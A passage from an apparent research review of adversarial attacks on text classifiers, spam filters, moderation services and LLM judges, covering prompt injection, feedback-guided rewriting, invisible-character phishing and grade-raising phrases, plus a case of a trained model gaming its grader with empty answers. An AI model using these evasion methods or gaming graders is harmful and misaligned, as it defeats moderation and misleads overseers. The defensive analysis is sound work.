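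Including the detector in the search is simple in principle. Instead of minimising only the classifier's loss for the wrong label, the attacker minimises

L(y′, f(x′)) + λ × d(x′),

where d(x′) is the detector's suspicion score for the altered text and λ determines how much it counts. GPT-2 and ELECTRA are free to download, so attackers can compute perplexity and find badly fitting words on their own computers. For RDE and the masking detectors, they also need the target classifier or a good substitute.

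As Yoo and colleagues point out, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker with partial knowledge of a detector for adversarial images could easily defeat it. There is less evidence for text, but it also suggests that attackers can evade detectors they know about. Moon and colleagues restricted attacks to common words, which removes the rare words that FGWS relies on, and some attacks still succeeded. An attacker with full access can also evade DARCY and RDE.

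The strongest reply is that a detector makes attacks harder even when attackers can evade it. Evading it rules out some alterations, which leaves the attacker with a lower success rate, clumsier text or more queries. Moon and colleagues found that attacks with common words are possible, but when Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the original words, the attacks became considerably weaker because fewer candidates were left.

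Yoo and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much accuracy detectors lose to attackers who know about them. RDE works partly because an ordinary attack stops just past the boundary between labels, where genuine texts are uncommon. They therefore let the attacks continue until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. The table shows the AUC of three detectors on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler.

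| Detector | BERT, ordinary attack | BERT, stronger attack | RoBERTa, ordinary attack | RoBERTa, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| FGWS | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| Perplexity | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.844 |

The stronger attack made RDE less reliable, but it made the other two detectors more reliable because it changed more words. Against RoBERTa, it also raised the average number of queries per text from 625 to 786. The defender can recover some of RDE's lost reliability by retraining briefly on 80 ordinary attacks, which raised its AUC against the stronger attack to 0.956 for BERT and 0.945 for RoBERTa.

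Yoo and colleagues then approximated an attacker with full access to the model. The resulting attacks evaded RDE, but their texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. They conclude that people or other kinds of detector would catch these texts. This supports using several detectors together, since an attacker who avoids one trace may leave another. But an attacker who knew about all the detectors would search for texts that pass every one, and Yoo and colleagues did not test that case.

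Detectors also burden some attackers more than others. Having to write clumsily matters more to someone posting fake reviews than to a troll. A spammer may not need to adapt, because if a detector misses 2% of attacks, about 200 out of 10,000 messages that fool the classifier will also get past the detector. Someone who needs one particular message to arrive would need 50 finished attacks on average, if each had an independent 2% chance of passing. At 100 queries per attack, that is 5,000 queries, which an operator who counts queries has a good chance of noticing.

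Recent work has adopted adaptive testing only in part. Zhu and colleagues assume attackers who can query the classifier but have no access to RTD-Guard, so the 2026 comparison doesn't show how much of its lead RTD-Guard would keep against attackers who did. Such an attacker might look for synonyms that ELECTRA rates as natural, or change many more words than the five that the detector masks. Changing more words is not enough by itself. TextFooler changed about 21 words in an average Yelp review in its original experiments, and RTD-Guard caught 99% of its attacks on Yelp. The attacker would probably also have to move the text well past the decision boundary, as in the experiment with RDE.

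*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) released its prompt injection detectors before testing them against attackers who knew about them, which is the wrong order. It then added a small test of one detector with 20 attacks and put off the full study to a later version.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) gives the attacker access to both the classifier's and the detector's scores, but the attack targets the detector. In its scenario, a website rejects posts that fail the classifier's check, runs the detector on the rest, and sends flagged posts to a human moderator. This only helps while the moderator has time to check the alarms and trusts them. If moderators can check 2,000 posts a day and an attacker sends 20,000 harmless posts that set off the detector, real attacks can go unchecked even though the classifier labels all the harmless posts correctly.

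## Classifiers built on large language models

Most of the classifiers in these experiments were trained on thousands of labelled texts. A large language model can classify texts without that training if given a written instruction that describes the labels.

Classifiers built on large language models are now about as accurate as specially trained ones. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) lists comparisons in which GPT-4o and similar models matched or beat specially trained classifiers at detecting phishing and spam. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 machine-written texts that people had sorted into hateful and harmless. Its F1 was 0.865, against 0.864 for the best dedicated detector. But it raised more false alarms. Of the texts GPT-5-mini flagged, people had labelled 82% as hateful, compared with 89% for the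 dedicated detector.

Accuracy also depends on how the operator words the instruction. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 200 emails, 20 of them phishing. Grok-3's F1 score was 0.69 with a bare instruction and 0.46 with one that listed five warning signs.

### Wide reading and a shared channel

An instructed model might be harder to fool because it was trained on so much text. Synonym attacks tend to rely on rare words, and few English words are rare in a large language model's training data. The model should also depend less on the quirks of one data set, such as the link between "nobody" and contradiction in SNLI.

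A classifier built on a large language model receives its instructions and the text it classifies through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. *From Insight to Exploit* tested this attack on five collections of harmful text. The attack succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time against Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, but at most 6% of the time against GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the gap to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in the user's text. Injected instructions are also easy to detect. A language model asked to look for them found every one without a false alarm, although an earlier wording of the request had flagged up to 92% of texts that contained none.

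Hasan and colleagues inserted one such instruction into 1,000 phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. These figures include emails that the models would have missed anyway, and Grok-3 misclassified 12% of a balanced test set without any attack. The injection may therefore have had very little effect.

When a language model moderates content alongside people, it can receive feedback from human reviewers as well as the post itself. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) shows experimentally that made-up reviewer feedback can make a language model reverse a correct judgement about hate speech.

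### Fixed edits

The language models of 2023 were easy to fool without any injected instruction. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, in which a model alters a text according to one of nine fixed recipes and then classifies the result. Three recipes change characters, three change words and three change the whole sentence, for instance by paraphrasing it. The attack tries all nine and succeeds if the model mislabels any version that passes a similarity filter.

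With a few sample edits to imitate, PromptAttack fooled GPT-3.5 on 75% of SST sentences and on an average of 48% of texts across six tasks. Without the samples, the average was 43% for GPT-3.5, and 51% and 63% for two sizes of Llama 2. Most of this success came from having nine attempts at each text. Even with the samples, synonym swaps alone fooled GPT-3.5 on only 6% of SST sentences, and paraphrasing alone on 39%.

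Two years later, *From Insight to Exploit* reported success rates of 0% to 1% for the same attack against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, even with the similarity filter switched off. Better models probably explain part of the drop, but the texts also changed. A film-review sentence may express its opinion in one word, while a severely toxic comment usually contains several insults, so a typo in one leaves the others intact. Neither study ran the old and new models on the same texts, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

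Rewriting a text once without feedback from the target classifier also has little effect. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o polish the language of 189 phishing emails that all three of their models had recognised. Afterwards, GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none.

### Rewriting with feedback

The main attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* use feedback from each failed attempt to guide the next. In the stronger design, one copy of a language model explains why the target gave a text its label. A second copy turns this explanation into rewriting advice, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the new version's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still gives the right label or the similarity score is too low, the cycle repeats, for up to eight rounds. The simpler design omits the explanation and advice and gives the rewriting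 copy only the pass or fail result of each test on the last attempt. Both designs need only the target's label.

The researchers sampled 100 spam text messages, 300 items from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political statements that fact-checkers had given their worst rating. They attacked only texts the target had labelled correctly. In these tests, the same model was both attacker and target.

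| Texts | GPT-4o, stronger design | GPT-4o, simpler design | Llama-3-70B, stronger design | Llama-3-70B, simpler design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 52% | 25% | 64% | 74% |
| Second spam collection | 47% | 44% | 61% | 75% |
| Hateful tweets | 97% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| False statements | 65% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The samples contained no harmless texts, so GPT-4o's accuracy of 87% to 100% before the attack measures how many harmful texts it caught, but not how often it would wrongly flag harmless ones.

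An attacker may not know which model a service uses. When GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama-3-70B was the target, the stronger design succeeded between 48% and 93% of the time, but the attacker could still query the target after every attempt. To test transfer, the researchers gave the successful texts to classifiers not used in the search, and these misclassified 68% to 100% of the texts. Most of these classifiers were small models, some trained for a single task, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to another large language model.

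With GPT-4o, the stronger design cost 7 cents per text on average and the simpler one 1.5 cents. If those averages hold for spam text messages, the simpler design is cheaper per successful message, at about 6 cents compared with 14, even though it succeeds less often.

The researchers also tried three defences. A perplexity filter with a false positive rate of 1% missed at least 91% of the texts from the stronger design, as expected for fluent prose. A language model asked whether somebody had manipulated the text missed at least 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of clean texts. Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the correct label for 16% to 25% of the altered spam, but for at most 10% of the other texts.

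### Did the harmful text stay harmful?

In these experiments, a language model checked whether each rewritten text was close enough to its original, and no person labelled the texts. The researchers' own inspection suggests that this check was too lenient. When Llama-3-70B did the scoring, many of the simpler design's successes against spam filters were short fragments of the original message, which probably explains why it beat the stronger design on spam. The researchers recommend using GPT-4o instead.

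The results for GPT-4o have problems too. In the published examples for tweets and toxic comments, the advice to the writer was to remove the offensive language. One tweet rated a woman out of ten and insulted her, and the new version gives the same rating to "this person". A comment full of swearing became a polite complaint about someone's Wikipedia edits. A moderator could reasonably allow both new versions, and if so, GPT-4o was right to change its answer. The researchers acknowledge that their rewritten hate speech seemed less aggressive.

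This also casts doubt on some of the other results. All of the rewritten tweets passed a separate hate-speech classifier, which could mean either that the attack transferred perfectly or that the tweets were no longer hateful. Similarly, paraphrasing could hardly restore a comment's toxic label if the comment was no longer toxic.

Rewording a false statement can also change what it claims. In one example, a claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company became a claim that he had supported the guarantee. The fact-checkers' verdict on the first claim doesn't establish whether the second is true.

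Rewritten spam should remain spam more often. In one example, a message urging the recipient to phone about an "important customer service announcement" became a longer message about changes to a bill, with the same phone number. The new message is still spam and perhaps more persuasive. But many other rewrites replaced links and numbers with placeholders. The researchers point out that a spammer could put the real details back, but the target classifier never classified that version and might catch it.

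How far the rates would fall depends on the share of rewritten texts that people would still give the original label. Suppose that share were 90% for spam text messages and 50% for hateful tweets, which are both guesses. The rate against GPT-4o would then drop from 52% to 46% for spam and from 97% to 48% for hateful tweets, and the two tasks would look about equally vulnerable. Judging from the examples, I think the rate would fall least for spam and most for hate speech and toxic comments.

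In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite claims using 23 persuasion techniques without making true claims false or false claims true. Annotators then judged 690 of the rewritten claims against the evidence, without seeing the originals. They found that for eight of the techniques, at least a fifth of the claims did not keep their original label, so the researchers dropped those techniques before running any attack.

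Another language model would be a cheaper judge. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 86% to 88% of labels, which is accurate enough to show whether most of the tweets were still hateful. But the judge might make the same mistakes as the target, which would then look like changes in the true label.

### Differences between models and between tests

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reported in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* that TextFooler fooled BERT 94% of the time, while RoBERTa and Flan-T5, Google's instruction-following model, resisted every attack. Very little of this difference can be attributed to the models. BERT had labelled only 48% of the film-review sentences correctly before the attack, about as well as random guessing. RoBERTa had a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia articles, and faced BERT-Attack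 instead of TextFooler. It was also attacked on only seven texts, and an attack that normally works a third of the time would fail on all seven about 6% of the time.

The choice of attack alone can produce such a gap. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded against one BERT classifier 67% of the time, while A2T, another synonym attack, succeeded 25% of the time on the same data.

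Models of similar size look much more alike when the task and attack are the same. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on altered multiple-choice exam questions. The average loss of accuracy rarely differed by more than five percentage points between models. Word swaps lowered accuracy more than typos did in all three.

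Leite and colleagues trained RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to label claims as true or false given the correct evidence. On a collection of short claims, synonym swaps, typos, back-translation and neutral paraphrases cut accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Persuasive rewrites using a randomly chosen technique cut it by up to 18 points. An attacker who could test 15 persuasion techniques on each claim and use the most damaging one reduced accuracy to between 13% and 16%. The number of attempts mattered far more than the choice of model, and the two larger models were no safer than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019 and has a small fraction of their parameters.

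The gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B under prompt injection is more likely to reflect a real difference between the models, because both were tested with the same attack on the same collections.

### Phrases that raise a grade

Language models also grade essays, summaries and other models' answers, and a pass mark turns these grades into labels. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for universal phrases that raise the grade when added to the end of any text. Their search builds a phrase one word at a time, choosing the word that raises the average score most. They ran it on FlanT5-xl, a small open model, using 40 summaries and 24 replies from conversations.

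Adding four words to the end of a text raised the average overall score from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.9 to 4.6 for replies. The attack is unlikely to change the grade a text deserves, since a few extra words at the end don't make a summary any better.

The phrases barely worked when the model had to choose the better of two texts. The attacked text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can exploit inputs that the model happens to score highly, but in a comparison it has to make the attacked text seem better than the other one. This protection requires many more queries for long lists of candidates if every pair is compared.

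They then tried the scoring phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Transfer was strong when the models graded how well a reply continued a conversation, weaker for overall quality and mixed for summaries. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), puts the highest success rate at about 70%. Detecting the phrases by perplexity gave an F1 of 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text, since half of the test texts contained a phrase.

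*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a more extreme case, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found by accident while training a model with another language model as its grader. The grader compared each answer with a reference solution and marked it correct or incorrect. Training collapsed when the model began to produce stock opening phrases with no answer after them, because the grader kept marking them correct. The researchers then gave ten such empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of graders. The table shows the results on a benchmark of questions from many subjects.

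| Grader | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 16% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The smaller Qwen model did much better than the larger one, so being larger did not protect a model. Further training helped. The researchers added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary examples. A grader trained on this mixture accepted none of the ten test phrases on the same benchmark and agreed with human graders as well as before. The test phrases were not in the training data, so this is stronger evidence than retraining on an attack and testing on the same one.

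Careful rewording can also raise the scores that language models give. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, paraphrased only the abstracts of rejected research papers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as reviewers. For papers written for one conference with a ten-point scale, the originals averaged 4.2 and paraphrases made without feedback averaged 4.6. Using the reviewers' scores to guide the search for paraphrases raised the average to as much as 6.4.

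Three doctoral students compared 64 of the abstracts with their originals and rated the match in meaning at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. An attack with no limits on meaning scored 0.5 to 0.7. These ratings show that a guided search can change a language model's judgement while people still see the same content. *From Insight to Exploit* lacks this evidence. The search is slow, because each of its 32 steps uses eight new abstracts and eight reviews of each, or about 2,000 reviews per paper. Scores rose from an average of 2.7 across conferences to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer model used in the search, but only to between 3.2 and 3.8 with a different one.

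### Newer systems

Published tests used older models than those now in use. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025. The attack on the commercial classifier Jev is more recent, but it targeted only one product.

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested 13 moderation systems, including commercial services and open models built to screen text for language-model applications. Their attack changes the look and layout of a message so that people can still read the abuse but the software mostly can't. With three queries per message, people recognised the harmful content more than 86% of the time, while the systems detected it less than 1% of the time. Readers can easily see the alterations, so the attack differs in kind from an inconspicuous paraphrase. But the researchers tested whether people still understood the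 messages, which is much stronger evidence that the meaning survived than a similarity score from a language model.

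## Email filters and moderation services in use

Evidence about classifiers in use comes from three sources. Security companies report attacks from real traffic, which shows what attackers do but seldom how often they succeed. Researchers also send altered texts to commercial services, which tests the real model, but usually without the other checks that a mail provider or website runs alongside it. Finally, researchers train their own copies of these classifiers, which they can study in full, but they can't measure how closely the copies resemble the originals.

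### The phishing campaign of February 2026

Microsoft discovered the best-documented attack in real traffic by accident, through a search rule it had written to find emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. People who hide such instructions often use Unicode tag characters, a copy of the ordinary alphabet that was meant for marking a text's language and has largely fallen out of use. Most screens don't display these characters, but any program that processes the email's raw text receives them.

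The first version of the rule repeatedly caught harmless messages containing the England, Scotland or Wales flag emoji, because those emojis include tag characters. After Microsoft excluded the emojis, the remaining matches were mostly mail from security gateways and mailbox providers, or from researchers testing the trick. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026, more than 1.3 million the next day, and about 2.37 million on 26 February, the busiest day.

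These messages offered business loans and lines of credit in a style typical of fraud and password theft, and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". About 96% of the matches came from finance-themed domains, whose names combined a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". On the first day, matches came from 148 of these domains. The mail almost stopped every weekend. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and heavy use of the trick ended after 15 May.

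Fortra, another security company, had documented the campaign before the senders adopted tag characters, and the campaign continued after they stopped using them. The senders used the characters for three months, which suggests they thought the characters helped. But inserting them takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence that the characters actually helped.

### What one invisible character does

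An invisible character in the middle of "funding" hides the word from a keyword search and also changes a neural classifier's input. Instead of a familiar token or sequence, the classifier may receive "fun", then a rare or unknown token for the invisible character, then "ding". This sequence was probably absent from its training data. Microsoft thinks fooling such classifiers is more useful to attackers than defeating keyword searches, because modern filters increasingly depend on classifiers. It does not report how much the character changed any classifier's output.

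To normalise a message, the filter deletes invisible characters from its own copy, which makes "funding" whole again, and only then searches for keywords or splits the text into tokens. Splitting the text first would break up the word. Since the filter changes only its own copy, emoji that need invisible characters, such as the Welsh flag, still reach the recipient intact. A filter can also recover the word by rendering the message as an image and extracting the text from that, as Microsoft's can. This takes more computing but also deals with text that the sender has hidden in other ways.

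The filter should record the characters before deleting them, because they are evidence of an attack. How likely a match is to be an attack depends on how common attacks are. Nearly all of the 21,000 matches on 8 February were presumably innocent, but if the same amount of innocent mail arrived the next day, it made up less than 2% of that day's matches. Microsoft recommends combining the characters with other signs, such as the pattern of the domain names.

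Older invisible characters are weaker evidence of fraud. In 2021 Microsoft described phishing emails with soft hyphens in their keywords, but ordinary emails contain soft hyphens too. A soft hyphen marks where a program may break a word at the end of a line, and is invisible unless the word breaks there. By 2026 many filters accounted for such characters, which may be why the loan scammers chose a rarer kind. But hardly anyone else used that kind, so their messages were easy to pick out.

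Normalisation works because a defender knows what the word looked like before the attack. Filters can't undo synonym substitutions or paraphrases this way, because a phrase such as "a muted and ungainly film" has no standard form to restore.

### What caught the messages

Microsoft flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. It used layers of filtering that check the reputation of the sender, the network address and the links, verify that the sender is authentic, look for imitations of known brands, and classify the content. The senders were also easy to trace, since about 92% of the volume in two weeks that Microsoft examined came from one small block of network addresses.

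Blocking every message with these addresses and links wasn't justified, because the addresses belonged to ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform that also delivers other companies' newsletters, and the links went through its tracking domains. Sending through the platform therefore gave the scammers some of its good reputation. ActiveCampaign replied that its own moderation reaches the same verdict on a message with or without the invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious.

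The 99% figure leaves less than 1% of messages, which could have been as many as 23,700 on the busiest day. Some of these may have been caught because of the tag characters themselves. The figure is also weak evidence of how well the trick worked on the text classifier. Microsoft counts its spam and phishing classifiers among the layers and does not break down the result, so the characters might have evaded those classifiers almost every time or hardly ever.

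Microsoft sells the filter, so it has an interest in a high count. But unlike most industry figures, its count includes messages that the other layers missed, because the search rule found messages by their characters, regardless of how the filter had classified them.

### Hidden benign text

An attacker can leave suspicious words intact and surround them with harmless ones that the recipient never sees. In July 2026 the email-security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing messages of this kind since April. Recipients saw an urgent offer of gift cards or expiring reward points, but the email's source code also contained stories, small talk or project notes, with plenty of words like "puppy", "training" and "book". The senders hid this text in several ways at once, so that it would stay hidden if one of them failed.

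Hidden text avoids the main drawback of the good-word attack on early spam filters. Visible extra words make a message look odd, so the attacker must limit them, but can add hidden words freely. Suppose a linear filter scores a 20-word lure at +6 and classifies anything above zero as spam. If the words of a hidden 400-word story average −0.02 each, they lower the score by 8, to −2, and the filter passes the message even though the recipient still reads only the 20-word lure.

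Barracuda also claims that language models can write a new story for every message, so the operator has no repeated passage to search for. It adds that a language model used as a filter may take the hidden story into account, because it processes the source code without distinguishing visible text from hidden text. Both claims are plausible, but Barracuda reports no test of either.

The million messages include only those Barracuda detected, and the report does not say what share evaded detection. The count would be the same whether Barracuda had caught a million out of 1.01 million or a million out of five million. It shows that the technique is common, at least in one large campaign, and that Barracuda can recognise it.

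Microsoft wrote in 2021 that it had been blocking emails with zero-size text "for many years", though it still saw surges that June and July. The obvious defence is to compare the email's source with what the recipient would see and classify only the visible text. Hidden text alone is a weaker warning sign than tag characters, because legitimate senders also use it, for example to adjust spacing.

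### Tests of commercial moderation services

Websites use paid or free moderation services, which take a text and return a verdict or a score. Researchers have attacked these services for almost a decade, and each result applies to the models in use at the time. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues showed that misspelled or oddly punctuated insults received lower scores from Perspective, Google's free service for rating how toxic a comment is. In 2018 TextBugger searched automatically for small changes to characters and words, and in 2021 *Bad Characters* used invisible characters and lookalike letters.

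Researchers have done little work on commercial systems other than Perspective and OpenAI's service. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial systems, notes that researchers know little about their failures.

More recently, Yang and colleagues ran TextBugger on the same services as their own attack, which targets the look and layout of messages. The table shows the share of harmful texts that each service failed to flag. The first and last columns are averages over five categories, such as hate and threats of violence, and the last column gives the result of a single attempt.

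| Service | Unaltered text | TextBugger | Layout attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 23.1% | 32.5% | 97.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 19.0% | 32.9% | 86.5% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.5% | 16.9% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 9.2% | 18.9% | 98.2% |

In the TextBugger column, Perspective missed a third of the harmful texts after the attack, but it also missed almost a quarter of harmful texts that were unaltered. The attack seems to have added only 8 to 14 percentage points to each service's miss rate. The true effect may be even smaller, because the services missed insults far more often than other harmful texts, and a test with many insults would have a higher miss rate even without the attack.

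The layout attack is far stronger. It scatters the words of an abusive sentence through a friendly hotel or film review and highlights them so that a person can pick them out. Much of its strength comes from the friendly words. When Yang and colleagues mixed abuse into benign text, it got past Perspective about 70% of the time without highlighting and 99% of the time with it. Padding a text with harmless words thus works on moderation services as well as on spam filters, although here the reader can see the padding.

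Yang and colleagues warned their participants to expect harmful content, so casual readers might overlook more of it. However, guessing doesn't explain the high recognition rates, because participants reported harmful content in entirely harmless texts only about 3% of the time.

A website that uses Perspective or Azure chooses the threshold score above which it treats a text as harmful. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 and also tried other thresholds, but none stopped the attack without making the service much less accurate on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless texts.

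Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so its figures too will soon describe a service that no longer exists. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. The three other services in the table were still running when Yang and colleagues tested them for their paper of June 2026. The researchers planned to notify the vendors only after the paper was accepted, so the results describe the services before the vendors had a chance to respond.

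### Posts that had already slipped through

Websites increasingly moderate with general-purpose language models, and people who post forbidden content revise it when it is blocked. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social-media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The people who wrote these posts had disguised advertising, gambling, abuse, pornography and spam with homophones, split characters and coded expressions.

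These posts are direct evidence that disguised text gets past real moderation. They don't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many similar posts the platforms blocked. The most successful disguises may also be missing, because somebody had to notice and report each post for it to be included.

Jian and colleagues, who mostly work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and similar disguises. They then searched for one rewriting strategy per group:

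1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator under test judges each new version.
3. The first model also scores each version from 0 to 1 for how well a person could still recognise the harmful intent.
4. The model studies the failures and proposes a better strategy, which replaces the old one only if it raises the group's average score.

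After 12 rounds, the researchers counted a rewrite as successful if the moderator passed it and the score for recognisable harm was at least 0.5. The table gives the success rates for four of the seven large models they tested and the average for all seven.

| Moderator | All posts | Abuse | Gambling and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
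| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Average of seven | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% |

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, perhaps because an insult has to be explicit, while a gambling advertisement can use code words its customers know. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds. The average success rate exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 groups, so a strategy that works on one post often works on many similar ones, much like the rewriting rules of Ribeiro and colleagues.

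The rates are about as high as those for GPT-4o in *From Insight to Exploit*, and here there is some human evidence that the rewrites stayed harmful. People checked a sample of rewrites that had passed the moderator, and agreed with the scoring model on 83.8% of those it counted as still harmful. If that share held throughout, about 67% of all posts would be confirmed successes. The scoring model also counted as harmless some rewrites that people found harmful. Jian and colleagues report that this mistake was the more common one, so they treat their own figure as a lower bound.

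Ordinary retraining made little difference. The attack's success rates against three small open models were between 90.6% and 92.2% before the models received extra training on real moderation data from platforms, and between 89.1% and 92.5% afterwards. That data was fixed in advance, and the attack started afresh against the retrained models. The experiment didn't test what a platform could achieve by retraining every week on the latest disguised texts.

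Two features of the test favour the attacker. The posts were already disguised before the first round, so the rewriting doesn't account for all of the 80.3%. The moderators also saw only the text, not the account's history or complaints from other users. In addition, the test contained no harmless posts. A moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly, so the ranking of the models may partly reflect how readily they raise false alarms.

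### BODEGA: misinformation in the laboratory

Classifiers that look for misinformation are harder to test in use because platforms disclose very little about them. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) built a laboratory substitute called BODEGA. Its four tasks are finding heavily partisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, false claims that come with evidence, and rumours in Twitter threads. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The researchers trained four classifiers for each task, from a small recurrent network to Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma, and ran eight published attacks on them.

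BODEGA gives each altered text a score,

confusion × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. The two similarities range from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the decision with a similarity of 0.7 in meaning and 0.9 in characters scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An attack that leaves the decision unchanged scores 0, even if its English is good.

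Multiplying the three numbers gives a low score to attacks that succeed by destroying the text. The syntax-controlled paraphrases of Iyyer and colleagues changed 82% of the decisions on news articles, but they had so little in common with the original articles that their average score was 0.00. The formula also marks down faithful paraphrases that use entirely different words, because their characters differ from the original's.

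BERT-Attack, which swaps words, did best in three of the four tasks. On average across the classifiers, it changed 90% of decisions on news articles and 62% on rumours. These percentages include cases in which the classifier was wrong at first and the attack corrected it, so they aren't quite attack success rates. This matters most for propaganda, where the classifiers were least accurate.

Przybyła and colleagues checked 80 of the altered texts by hand and judged that 82.5% kept their meaning or lost it only in unimportant places. They picked the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task, all from attacks on the weakest classifier, so a typical altered text probably keeps its meaning less well. Even among these, some attacks changed the correct answer. One changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false.

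Bigger models were not reliably safer. When the attacker had to make false claims pass as true, the best attack score was 27% higher against the largest Gemma model than against BERT. But on partisan news, the same Gemma model was much harder to attack, with a best attack score of 0.31 compared with 0.57 against BERT.

### Fifty attempts instead of nine hundred

BODEGA lets the attacker send any number of queries and see the classifier's confidence each time. Its creators acknowledge that platforms allow neither. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) later tested how much unlimited querying matters in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. They estimated that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and they limited attackers to 50 queries per text.

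They also designed a new attack, TREPAT, for this limit. A language model rewrites each part of the text in a different style, such as a less formal one. In the simple version, the attacker tries these rewrites unchanged. In the full version, the attacker breaks each rewrite into small edits, such as replacing "discontent" with "unease", and applies them one by one until the decision changes.

The third column of the table gives BODEGA's results for BERT-Attack with no query limit, averaged over four classifiers, and the average number of queries. The remaining columns give the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed within 50 queries.

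| Texts | Average length in words | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | TREPAT, small edits | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% (76 queries) | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 83% (153 queries) | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 62% (860 queries) | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 90% (910 queries) | 0% | 19% | 30% |

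On news articles, the most successful attack, BERT-Attack, changes no decisions under the query limit. It first removes each word in turn to find out which ones matter, so an average article would take about 700 queries before the first swap. When the researchers made it pick words at random instead, it changed 11% of the decisions.

A limit on queries therefore protects long texts much better than short ones, and it protects them better against word swaps than against rewriting. Whole rewrites changed the content more, particularly in propaganda sentences, where their similarity in meaning to the originals averaged only 0.54. Two linguists compared TREPAT's small edits or rewrites with the best competing attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT as better at preserving the meaning 64% to 75% of the time. This comparison shows that TREPAT did better than word swaps, but it doesn't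 measure how many of its texts kept their label.

TREPAT depends on the classifier's confidence score, such as a rating of 27% credible for a text. A real platform would typically only accept or reject the post. The researchers deliberately kept this dependence so that the program would be useful to a company testing its own filter but not to an attacker.

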